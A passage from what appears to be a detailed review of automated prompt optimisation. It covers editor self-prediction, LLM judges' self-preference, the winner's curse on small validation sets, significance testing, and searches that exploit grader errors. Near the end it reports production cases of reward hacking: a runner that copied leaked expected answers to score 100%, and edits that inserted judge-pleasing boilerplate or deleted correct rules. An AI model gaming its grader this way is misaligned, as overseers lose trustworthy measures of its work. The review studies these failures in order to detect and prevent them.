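The editor predicted about half of the repairs, much better than chance, but missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that broke. These figures come from a single run of ten rounds, and some tasks will have changed from pass to fail by luck, which no editor could predict. Most of the improvement came from parts of the agent other than the prompt. When Lin and colleagues put only the new system prompt into the original agent, its success rate fell from 69.7% to 67.4%, or by about two tasks.

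Failing to foresee breakages matters because they are so common. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise their own code. In its main run on software problems, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. An editor that could foresee the repairs but not the breakages would expect a large gain from an edit with almost no net benefit.

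He also checked whether each edit repaired the failure that prompted it. Of the 145 edits, 12 did, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. This may be partly because the system asks for general improvements rather than a fix for one task. The link between seeing a failure and repairing it was stronger in a controlled experiment where small models revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 points more often after seeing it than after seeing another of the same type. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Even successful repairs did not reliably improve results on new tasks.

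A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that an edit works. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an editor whose changes were well reasoned but left a core of hard tasks unsolved and did little better than simple baselines. Many of the editor's notes recorded facts that a competent agent could have discovered during the task.

Making the runner its own editor doesn't help much, because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact questions of an evaluation and predicted how often they would behave in a given way. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.24. When they saw a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same record.

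Lin and colleagues' comparison is the closest available test of how well an editor judges its own edits. A more direct test would have an editor accept or reject several hundred prompt edits by reading them, and would then try all of them on the runner, including the rejected ones. No such study seems to have been published.

### Measuring self-preference

Research on self-preference grew quickly after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* in 2024. They asked models to compare summaries of news articles, including some summaries the models had written themselves. The models could often recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them, as Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Breaking the Mirror*. Models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both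 recognition and preference.

A model can prefer its own text without being biased, because the text may be better. A strong model's answers usually are better than a weak one's, so a fair judge would choose them most of the time. Later studies therefore used questions with known answers and counted only the cases in which the judge had answered incorrectly and its competitor correctly, so that any vote for itself was a mistake.

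A model that can't solve a mathematics problem may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so choosing its own wrong answer over a right one doesn't prove that it favours its own work. If it guesses between the two, it will pick the wrong one half the time, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They take a question that the judge got wrong and find another model that also got it wrong. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one, and then compares the other model's wrong answer with the same right one. Write $s(a, b)$ for the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$. Self-preference is then the average of

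$$s(o_{\text{own}},\, o_{\text{right}}) - s(o_{\text{other}},\, o_{\text{right}}),$$

where $o_{\text{own}}$ and $o_{\text{other}}$ are the two wrong answers. An unsure judge gives about the same probability to both, so the difference is close to zero. For open-ended tasks, which have no right answer, other language models decide which output is better.

The table shows some of the results. The middle column is how often the judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse, and the last column subtracts how often it did the same for another model's answer.

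| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics (MATH500) | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

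Qwen2.5 3B voted for its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems 48% of the time and for other models' wrong solutions about 50% of the time, so these votes do not show that it favoured its own work. Controlling for votes for other models' wrong solutions removed, on average, 98.8% of the apparent bias on MATH500. It removed 89.6% across all the experiments, which included 37,448 comparisons.

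However, the MATH500 figure averages the percentage reductions of eleven judges, and a judge whose score falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Seven judges scored below zero, which offsets the bias that remained in others. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong solutions by 20 points, although it had only 20 wrong solutions to test.

On MMLU, a significant preference remained in seven of the eleven judges. In the Qwen2.5 family it grew with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for successively larger models. On translation and truthfulness, the remaining preference was between 3 and 12 points. The growth with size matters for prompt optimisation because the editor is usually a large model, but none of these judges is as capable as the frontier models of late 2026, so the trend may not continue that far.

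Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment from 2024, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were worse, so this result depends on the accuracy of its labels.

The control assumes that the two wrong answers are about equally bad. If the other model's were usually worse, a fair judge would reject them more often and appear to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways, for instance by using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar but noisier results. They also found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own wrong answers as on those of other models, which supports the view that many of these votes are guesses.

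Frontier models may face the same difficulty with open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Tasks in an earlier round included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A model that can't produce work of that standard may also fail to recognise it. If it chose its own output over a better piece by a person, the choice alone would not show whether it favoured its own work or couldn't see why the other was better. Having it compare the human work with another model's output would help to tell these apart. Either fault would make it a poor judge of open-ended work, which is where people most often want an LLM judge.

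### Style and shared beliefs

A judge may prefer its own answer because of how it is written or because of what it claims. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They gave five models long passages with multiple-choice questions and had each model choose an answer and explain it. Each model then judged pairs of answers that included its own. Mahbub and Feng showed every pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

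The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons, but it won 66% according to the answer key. The models also had to identify their own answers in a separate conversation. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, recognising its own answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63.

If models favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and became more accurate in the cases where they had been wrong. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had not written either answer, so a drop in the quality of the altered answers can't explain most of the improvement.

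Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both were in the judge's style. This should have removed any remaining clue from the wording, but recognition and self-preference both increased. They attribute this to "shared belief", meaning that the two answers still made different claims and the judge chose the claim it agreed with.

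It also suggests that the correlation could arise even if models had no ability to recognise their own writing. When a model has to guess which of two answers it wrote, the natural guess is the one it agrees with, which is also the one it will judge to be correct.

Style seems to have some effect of its own. Mahbub and Feng paired the competitor's correct choice with an explanation the judge had written for it. The three stronger models then accepted that choice more often, but the two weaker ones did not.

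Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same task with three of these five models. The preference disappeared for the two weakest, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fell from 35.3% to 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout. Their test did not include DeepSeek-V3, which had shown the clearest bias.

Beliefs that a judge shares with the model it grades are harder to remove as a source of bias than a familiar style, because the judge needs its beliefs to grade anything. Telling it to be fair may achieve little. When Barzdukas and colleagues reminded Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference, the reminder corrected none of its biased verdicts.

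### Judging in the conversation that produced the text

A model that judges its own work in the same conversation could resist changes to it, as a human author might, because the text it is continuing contains its earlier decisions. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with tasks that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

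A model wrote a draft that broke one of the rules. The researchers then found a small correction that, according to the program, fixed the problem without breaking another rule. They offered the correction to the model that wrote the draft, in its original conversation, and to a model from a different family, in a new one. They told neither model that the correction was valid.

Across 85 drafts from four mid-range models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections, while the other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point gap could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writer to 2.7 points more). Guey and Bougault caution that their sample could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points.

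The comparison also can't separate the effect of authorship from each model's general strictness, because the second model always came from another family. When judging their own work, models from every family rejected between 14% and 18% of the corrections, while outside judges rejected between 9% and 44%. Having every model judge every draft would have separated the two effects.

For prompt optimisation, the experiment's main limitation is that all the corrections were good. It shows that authors accept valid changes to their drafts about as readily as outsiders do. Guey and Bougault's design can't detect whether an editor that grades its own edits would approve a bad change it had just argued for. They also note that models' bias towards their own work is clearest when they judge the general quality of a text, and cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which repeated rounds of self-revision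 amplified the bias.

### When the runner writes the outputs

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between its own answer and one it didn't write. A prompt optimiser usually compares two outputs from the same runner, one for each prompt. The judge therefore wrote either neither output, as when GPT-5 judges two replies by GPT-4o, or both, as when GPT-4o-mini judges two of its own. Authorship by itself doesn't favour the new prompt in either case, so the bias figures for direct comparisons probably overstate the problem for prompt optimisers.

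The editor can still influence the outputs through its instructions. It might tell the runner to begin every reply with a short summary and end with a list of next steps, because the editor's model would write replies that way. The new replies would then resemble the judge's style more than the old ones did. Mahbub and Feng's results suggest that strong judges respond to this resemblance, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains when a weaker model writes the replies.

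Self-preference applies more directly if the judge reads the prompts themselves. In the first round, the editor would compare a person's seed prompt with its own revision, so any preference for its own text would favour the edit. In later rounds, both prompts may be the editor's, and this advantage would mostly disappear.

An experiment could measure the bias for prompt edits by having two models each write edits and judge everyone's. An answer key would identify the edits that don't help. Let $r_{XY}$ be the share of model $Y$'s useless edits that model $X$ approves. The two models' combined preference for their own edits is

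$$(r_{AA} - r_{AB}) - (r_{BA} - r_{BB}).$$

Suppose A approves 40% of its own useless edits and 25% of B's, while B approves 30% of A's and 25% of its own. A favours its own edits by 15 points, but B also approves A's edits 5 points more often than its own, so A's edits seem to be more persuasive in general. Subtracting the 5 points from the 15 leaves 10, or an average of 5 for each model. This design also cancels out differences in strictness, which Guey and Bougault's could not. It still would not separate favouritism from shared belief, because either could lead a model to approve its own bad edit.

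If the judge and the editor make the same mistake, the judge can miss a bad prompt edit, whichever model writes the outputs. Suppose no staff decisions are available for the ticket from the customer whose checkout page crashed. The editor reasonably treats it as a technical fault and adds a rule that all crashes go to the technical queue. The runner follows the rule. A judge using the editor's model reads the ticket the same way and marks the answer correct, even in a new conversation and without seeing the prompt. A model from another AI company would very likely do the same, because it also lacks the information that the billing team handles failed payments. The mistake would be found only when someone from the business that received the ticket looked at it.

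## Picking the best of many prompts on few examples

An answer key from the billing team would expose the mistaken rule about crashes. But even with a perfect key, a better score can be luck, because the loop tests prompts on only a few examples. In its first round, the ticket company's loop accepted the payment rule because the validation score rose from twelve to fourteen out of twenty tickets. The old prompt might have scored higher on a different twenty.

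### How luck produces a gain

Suppose a prompt sorts a share $p$ of all tickets correctly. Its score on $n$ randomly drawn tickets varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true accuracy is 70% and the company tests 50 tickets, the standard error is 6.5 points. A single prompt's score is as likely to be too high as too low. But when a loop tests many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high, because the winner is usually a prompt that happened to do better on this sample than it would in general. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it doesn't depend on any training, so freezing the runner doesn't prevent it.

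Now suppose the editor writes twenty prompts and every one has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best score among $K$ prompts will average about

$$p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty prompts $\kappa_K$ is 1.87, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or about 82%. The loop would report a gain of 12 points although all the prompts are equally good. With 1,000 tickets, the expected best score is only 73%.

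| Prompts tried | Best score on 50 examples | On 200 examples | On 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 77% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| 100 | 86% | 78% | 74% |

The table overstates the effect for a real loop, which tests every prompt on the same examples. Most of the prompts will fail on an ambiguous ticket, so their errors are correlated, and the shared part of the error doesn't affect their ranking. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the spurious gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, which reduces it from 12 points to between 8 and 9.

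### Measured gaps between validation and test scores

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) reports an extreme case. On a reasoning task, a search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.40 to 0.80 on the development (validation) set, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test set. The development set had five examples and the test set ten, so right answers rose from two to four on the first and from two to five on the second. Taneja estimates that the search evaluated about eight prompts per task. If eight prompts each had a true accuracy of 40% and made errors independently, the best of them would get at least four out of five right about half the time. The grader, GPT-5, also rejected some sound answers over their wording, so luck in the choice of examples isn't the only possible explanation.

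*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports a much larger study that used fixed scoring rules instead of a judge. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for twenty rounds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model read four failures and wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the validation set. Hu and Tang ran each setting eight times and tested the final instructions on 600 held-out examples. The gap in the table is the final validation score minus the held-out accuracy, in points.

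| Runner and task | Real gain, 16 validation examples | Gap, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 validation examples | Gap, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77, the task most like the ticket sorter, validation scores rose by an average of 12.5 points with 16 validation examples, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A team that looked only at the validation scores in its logs would have reported a large improvement.

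GEPA's validation scores had the same problem when Qwen3.5-4B was the runner and the larger Qwen3.8-27B was the editor. After 2,250 rollouts with 16 validation examples, the validation gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. On Banking77, the validation gain was 22.5 points and the real gain was 3.7. With 256 validation examples, the two gains were within 4 points of each other on both tasks. This bias doesn't affect Agrawal and colleagues' published results, because they come from separate test sets.

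However, a small validation set did not always lead to a worse prompt. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 examples as with 256, perhaps because validating each prompt on fewer examples let it build a pool of 91 prompts instead of 9. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, but on TREC the larger set raised its real gain from 5.8 points to 11.4. A team with few examples may therefore find a good prompt without being able to tell how good it is.

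Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap with GPT-5 as editor. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. Their searches produced at most three candidates each, so they were less likely to pick a prompt that had scored well by luck.

### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout gives an unbiased score as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. Each choice based on its scores passes some information about those examples into the prompt, even if the editor never sees the examples themselves.

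Suppose a holdout has 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 62 or 63%, another example of the winner's curse. The person could score higher by keeping every set that scored above 50% and answering each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would score about 70% on the holdout but still only 50% on new questions. The person never sees the correct answers, but can use the scores to pick the sets that match them more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

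Machine learning competitions face this problem because teams see their scores on hidden data and then submit again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives a team a new score only if its submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. A submission that does slightly better by luck then gets the same score as before, so the team learns little from it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that halving the permitted error on such a leaderboard takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for an ordinary one-off test. Dwork and colleagues, in work from the same year cited by Hu and Tang, also limit the overfitting that reusing the same data can cause.

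In prompt loops, validation scores become more inflated as the rounds go by. In Hu and Tang's main runs with 16 validation examples, the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 in the second half of the search. With 256 examples, the inflation grew from zero to 1.7 points. Scores on the test set in Martin's hill-climbing procedure could become inflated in the same way.

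Drawing new validation examples each round did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The loop accepted twice as many edits, and a larger share of them were harmful. The real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with a reused set. Their explanation is that a lucky score on a reused set makes the current instruction hard to beat, which keeps out some bad edits as well as good ones. The comparison had only three runs per version, so it is weak evidence against fresh examples in general.

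Some published scores are also chosen using the test set. In the StablePrompt comparison, Chen followed StablePrompt's practice of reporting the best test score among the five prompts with the highest training rewards. Chen acknowledges that this makes the scores optimistic, although both versions of the optimiser benefited from the same rule.

### Testing whether a gain is real

The best way to compare the old and new prompts is to run both on the same examples and look only at the answers that changed between right and wrong. If the prompts are equally good, each change is as likely to be a fix as a new error. The exact McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would split the changes at least as unevenly as observed.

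Suppose the payment rule fixed three of the validation tickets and broke one. Four tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as three to one 62.5% of the time, so the rise from twelve to fourteen is no evidence of improvement. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a prompt beat its baseline on eight cases and lost on three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, the corresponding probability was 22% for a lead of 71.5% to 69.5% on 200 questions.

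Mitra and Mahmud published enough detail to apply the test to all nine of their configurations. Only two gains are significant at the 5% level, both with GPT-4.1 Mini as runner. The new prompt fixed twelve answers and broke two on IFBench, and fixed ten and broke none on the privacy task. The other seven results, some of them positive, could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test assumes that the new prompt was fixed before the test. If a team tries many prompts on the test examples and picks the winner, it should compare the winner's gain with the gain that luck would give the best of that many. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, do this with saved answers and no further model calls:

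1. Draw a random sample of the test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculate every prompt's gain over the seed prompt.
2. Subtract the gain each prompt had on the real test set, so that no prompt is better than the seed on average.
3. Record the largest remaining gain, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

The average of the recorded gains is the gain expected for the best prompt from luck alone. Every prompt is scored on the same sample each time, so the calculation allows for their correlated errors. Marchenko and Somov tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments and measured accuracy on whichever of eight identity groups the runner handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck. Even on the whole test set of more than 3,500 comments, the best gain was 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 expected from luck. On a second task, recognising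 contradictions between sentences, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from luck, so that improvement was probably real.

### How many examples a 3-point gain needs

Let $\Delta$ be the true gain and $q$ the share of examples on which exactly one of the two prompts is right. Hu and Tang give the variance of the measured gain as $(q-\Delta^2)/n$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, a team needs about

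$$n = \frac{7.85\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

examples, where 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the normal distribution. For a gain of 3 points:

| Share of outcomes that change | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 35% | 3,050 |

In Mitra and Mahmud's tests, between 6% and 35% of outcomes changed, so detecting a 3-point gain usually takes 500 to 3,000 examples when both prompts are tested on the same examples. Testing each prompt on a separate sample would take about 3,550 examples per prompt to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73%. Larger gains are much easier to detect, and a 5-point gain needs only about 300 examples when 10% of outcomes change.

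Running the same examples several times is at best a partial substitute for using more examples. It averages out randomness in the runner's answers. Even with random sampling switched off, nearly 10% of Hu and Tang's mathematics results changed between some runs of the same instruction. Repetition also helps when the judge is inconsistent. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), such a judge scored prompts on 24 validation tasks, and the gap between validation and held-out scores ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across searches. But repetition can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tickets, and neither repetition nor more examples will remove a grader's systematic errors.

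### A minimum gain and a final test

A loop can also demand a minimum gain before it accepts an edit. How large that should be depends on how many edits are harmful. In Hu and Tang's instrumented runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. For a single decision on fresh examples, with independent errors, they give the best threshold as

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

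where $\mu$ is the average true effect of an edit, $s$ is the standard deviation of those effects and $e$ is the standard error of the measured gain. Suppose edits lower accuracy by 2 points on average, their effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and 10% of outcomes change. With 50 validation examples, the loop should require a gain of at least 2.5 points. With 500 examples, a quarter of a point is enough.

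In Hu and Tang's experiments, such thresholds improved single decisions but not whole searches that reused one validation set. On TREC with 16 examples, requiring a significant McNemar test at every round rejected so many useful edits that the final prompts were 7 and 12 points less accurate than those from a loop that accepted any improvement. A team may therefore do better to accept any improvement during the search and apply the strict test only at the end.

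*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a final test on 47 held-out consultations. The team measured the original prompt on them before the search began, then tested the winner on them once. Gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used for selection did not appear on the held-out set, so the team kept its original prompts. Even a small held-out set is useful. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples, the average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

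The ticket company has years of sorted tickets, so it can run a much larger test. If each ticket and its instructions total 500 tokens, running two prompts on 1,740 tickets with GPT-4.1 nano would cost less than 20 cents.

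## How the search exploits errors in the grader

A test on 1,740 tickets makes luck an unlikely explanation for a gain, but the gain could still come from a mistake that the grader makes consistently. Using many examples tends to cancel out random errors but not consistent ones, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will favour prompts that trigger these consistent errors.

Suppose the ticket company uses an LLM judge to score its replies to customers. The judge's scores, from 0 to 1, match the staff's, except that it adds 0.3 to any reply that quotes company policy. With the seed prompt, only 2% of replies do, so the judge overrates the average reply by 0.006. If the company compared the two sets of scores on 200 replies, it would find about four disagreements and reasonably conclude that the judge was excellent. But an edit that makes the runner quote policy every time raises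 the average score by 0.294. An edit that made the replies better by 0.05 would score lower. The loop keeps whichever prompt scores higher, so it can exploit the judge's error even if the editor has no information about it.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi argues that a biased grader gives a wrong score when used once, but keeps pushing an optimisation loop in the wrong direction. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. The same judge praised code that silently discarded every error as "defensive". Both mistakes favoured code that looked tidy, which an editor can easily prompt for.

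A biased judge can also stop a loop from correcting itself. *The Blind Curator* (2026) examines agents that build a library of skills and remove the ones that fail. If the judge misses the failures, the agent keeps the bad skills.

### The gap between score and quality

Let $\hat{J}(p)$ be the average proxy score of the runner's outputs with prompt $p$, and let $J(p)$ be their average task quality on the same scale. The proxy gap is

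$$g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p).$$

In the policy example, the edit widens the gap from 0.006 to 0.3. A gap that is the same for every prompt doesn't mislead the search, so what matters is how much it changes from the seed prompt $p_0$. In September 2026, Wahi gave a limit on this change in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*:

$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}.$$

Here $M$ is the range of the grader's error. If the grader overrates some outputs by up to 0.3 and underrates others by up to 0.1, $M$ is 0.4. The other quantity, $d$, measures how far the runner's behaviour has moved from the baseline. For one input, write $\pi_p(y)$ for the probability that the runner produces output $y$ with prompt $p$. Then $d$ is the average over all inputs of

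$$\sum_y \pi_p(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(y)}{\pi_{p_0}(y)},$$

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the new prompt changes nothing, and it becomes large when outputs that used to be rare become common.

The proof starts from the fact that the average error can change only if probability moves from some outputs to others. Moving a share $T$ of the probability changes the average by at most $M \times T$, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits $T$ to $\sqrt{d/2}$. With an $M$ of 0.4 and a $d$ of 0.02, for example, the average error can change by at most 0.04. The bound is useful only when $d$ is below 2, because at 2 it reaches $M$, and the change can never exceed $M$ anyway.

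Some optimisers limit how much text the editor may change, as SkillOpt does with its fixed number of edits per step. This doesn't limit $d$, because $d$ depends on the runner's behaviour. The instruction "Always quote company policy" is four words, but if the runner follows it, the share of replies that quote policy rises from 2% to 100%. That alone makes $d$ at least 3.9, which leaves the bound too loose to be useful to the company. Wahi also points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that small edits add up over many rounds. Measuring $d$ is often impractical because it requires the probabilities of the runner's outputs, which a company that rents a model may not be able to see.

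When the company chooses among several outputs, $d$ does have a limit. If the runner writes $n$ replies with the seed prompt and the company sends the highest-scoring one, $d$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for four replies.

A small $d$ limits how much the gap can grow, but a larger $d$ doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the grader gives the second full marks. The gap starts at 0.33. Moving most of the probability to the first output is a big change in behaviour ($d$ is 0.28), but it shrinks the gap to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability from 33% to 40% is a much smaller change ($d$ is 0.013), but it widens the gap to 0.40.

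*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how stricter selection on an imperfect score affects output quality. If exceptionally good outputs are more common than exceptionally large grading errors, stricter selection keeps improving quality. As the large errors become relatively more common, further selection becomes useless and eventually harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, but they suggest that a grader's average error is a poor guide to how well it will withstand a search.

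### An example with five outputs

Wahi also calculates an example in which a limited change does severe damage. The runner has five possible outputs, A to E. For the ticket company, A could be a polite reply that doesn't address the customer's problem, and C a reply that solves it.

| Output | Task quality | Proxy score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 91.9% |
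| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% | 7.5% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 16% | 0.5% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The grader scores three outputs exactly right and is off by 0.05 on a fourth. Its one serious mistake is scoring A at 0.90.

Wahi imitates a prompt with limited influence by letting the search adjust a single number, $t$, between −2 and 2. The method multiplies each output's probability by $e^{tf}$, where $f$ is −1 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C, 1.5 for D and 2 for E, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The search picks $t = -2$, which gives the highest average proxy score. Before rescaling, this multiplies A's probability by about 7.4 and divides C's by the same amount.

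The proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while task quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The gap between them grows by 0.39, from 0.44 to 0.83. Here $M$ is 0.95 and $d$ is 0.44, so the bound would have allowed an increase of 0.44. Half the replies were already of the kind that the grader overrated, so the search didn't have to find an unusual output to exploit it.

With another grader, which overrates only the rare outputs D and E, the same kind of limited change raises task quality from 0.31 to 0.60. But drawing more and more outputs and keeping the one with the highest score from that grader improves quality only up to about 0.68. Quality then falls towards 0.10, because the selection increasingly returns E. The same grader can therefore be safe with one method and harmful with another. Wahi calculated these results from the numbers above without running a language model, and a real prompt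 can change behaviour in many more ways than a single adjustable number can.

### Four failures in production

Wahi ran prompt-optimisation loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality, and recorded eleven kinds of grading failure. In four of them, a grading fault raised the score without improving the work.

In one case, the runner checked contract clauses for violations and explained its findings, and an LLM judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the editor told the runner to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the runner's precision in identifying violations did not change. The unchanged precision shows only that the runner's findings were no better than before. Some of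 the newly accepted explanations may have deserved to pass, since Wahi also describes a judge that rejected a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

In another case, a placeholder replaced the contents of the rubric and looked like an improvement because the parser defaulted to a rating of 3. Every component worked as designed, and no one noticed the mistake until a person audited the result.

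A third failure started with a wrong label. A program converted reviewers' feedback into an answer key by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement compliant even though mandatory tax clauses were missing. The runner correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the editor deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the runner worse at checking agreements.

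False labels did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, where the editor mostly added general advice. Here the prompt contained a correct, specific rule that conflicted with the false label, so the editor could do harm by deleting it. Corrupted feedback can reduce accuracy, and Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that it can also make an optimised prompt unsafe.

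The last failure was a leak. In early tests, the runner could open files, and its workspace still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers, which it copied word for word. On a suite of 47 contract cases, it scored 100% with the leak and 68.1%, or 32 cases, without the files and tools. On five other suites, it also scored 100% with the leak, but between 35.3% and 88.9% without it. The leak became apparent because the runner passed a badly written case whose expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer.

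In this last case the runner exploited the grading, rather than the editor. A prompt search could still make such a leak worse by favouring instructions that send the runner to look for files. Wahi's later checks rejected three edits that told the runner to read files or run commands. A false score of 100% also hides the failures the editor needs to see.

All four cases come from one engineer's account of internal systems that Wahi can't release. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Every pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one proprietary family. In the code-quality suite, a model calibrated against human engineers supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Some figures are also hard to interpret. The suites that grade explanations have at most 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the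 two percentages apparently cover different sets of cases.

The account is nevertheless good evidence that such failures happen. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance can't explain the 15-case difference between the leaked and clean runs. The runner's recorded reasoning also included a plan to copy the expected answer. The drop in average error from 0.96 to 0.92 with the emptied rubric is small enough to be noise, but a placeholder is useless as a rubric whatever its score.

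How often they happen is much less clear, because Wahi recorded problems that came up during other work. The checks in PROCTOR, the architecture Wahi built in response, logged 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds. Six of these involved edits that had lowered the score, which is an ordinary search failure rather than reward hacking. The checks rejected nothing on the largest suite.

### Whether self-grading was the cause

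Replacing the judge with a model from another company would have made no difference in three of the four cases.

| Failure | What was wrong | Would a judge from another model family have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied vocabulary | The LLM judge relied on standard terms | Possibly |
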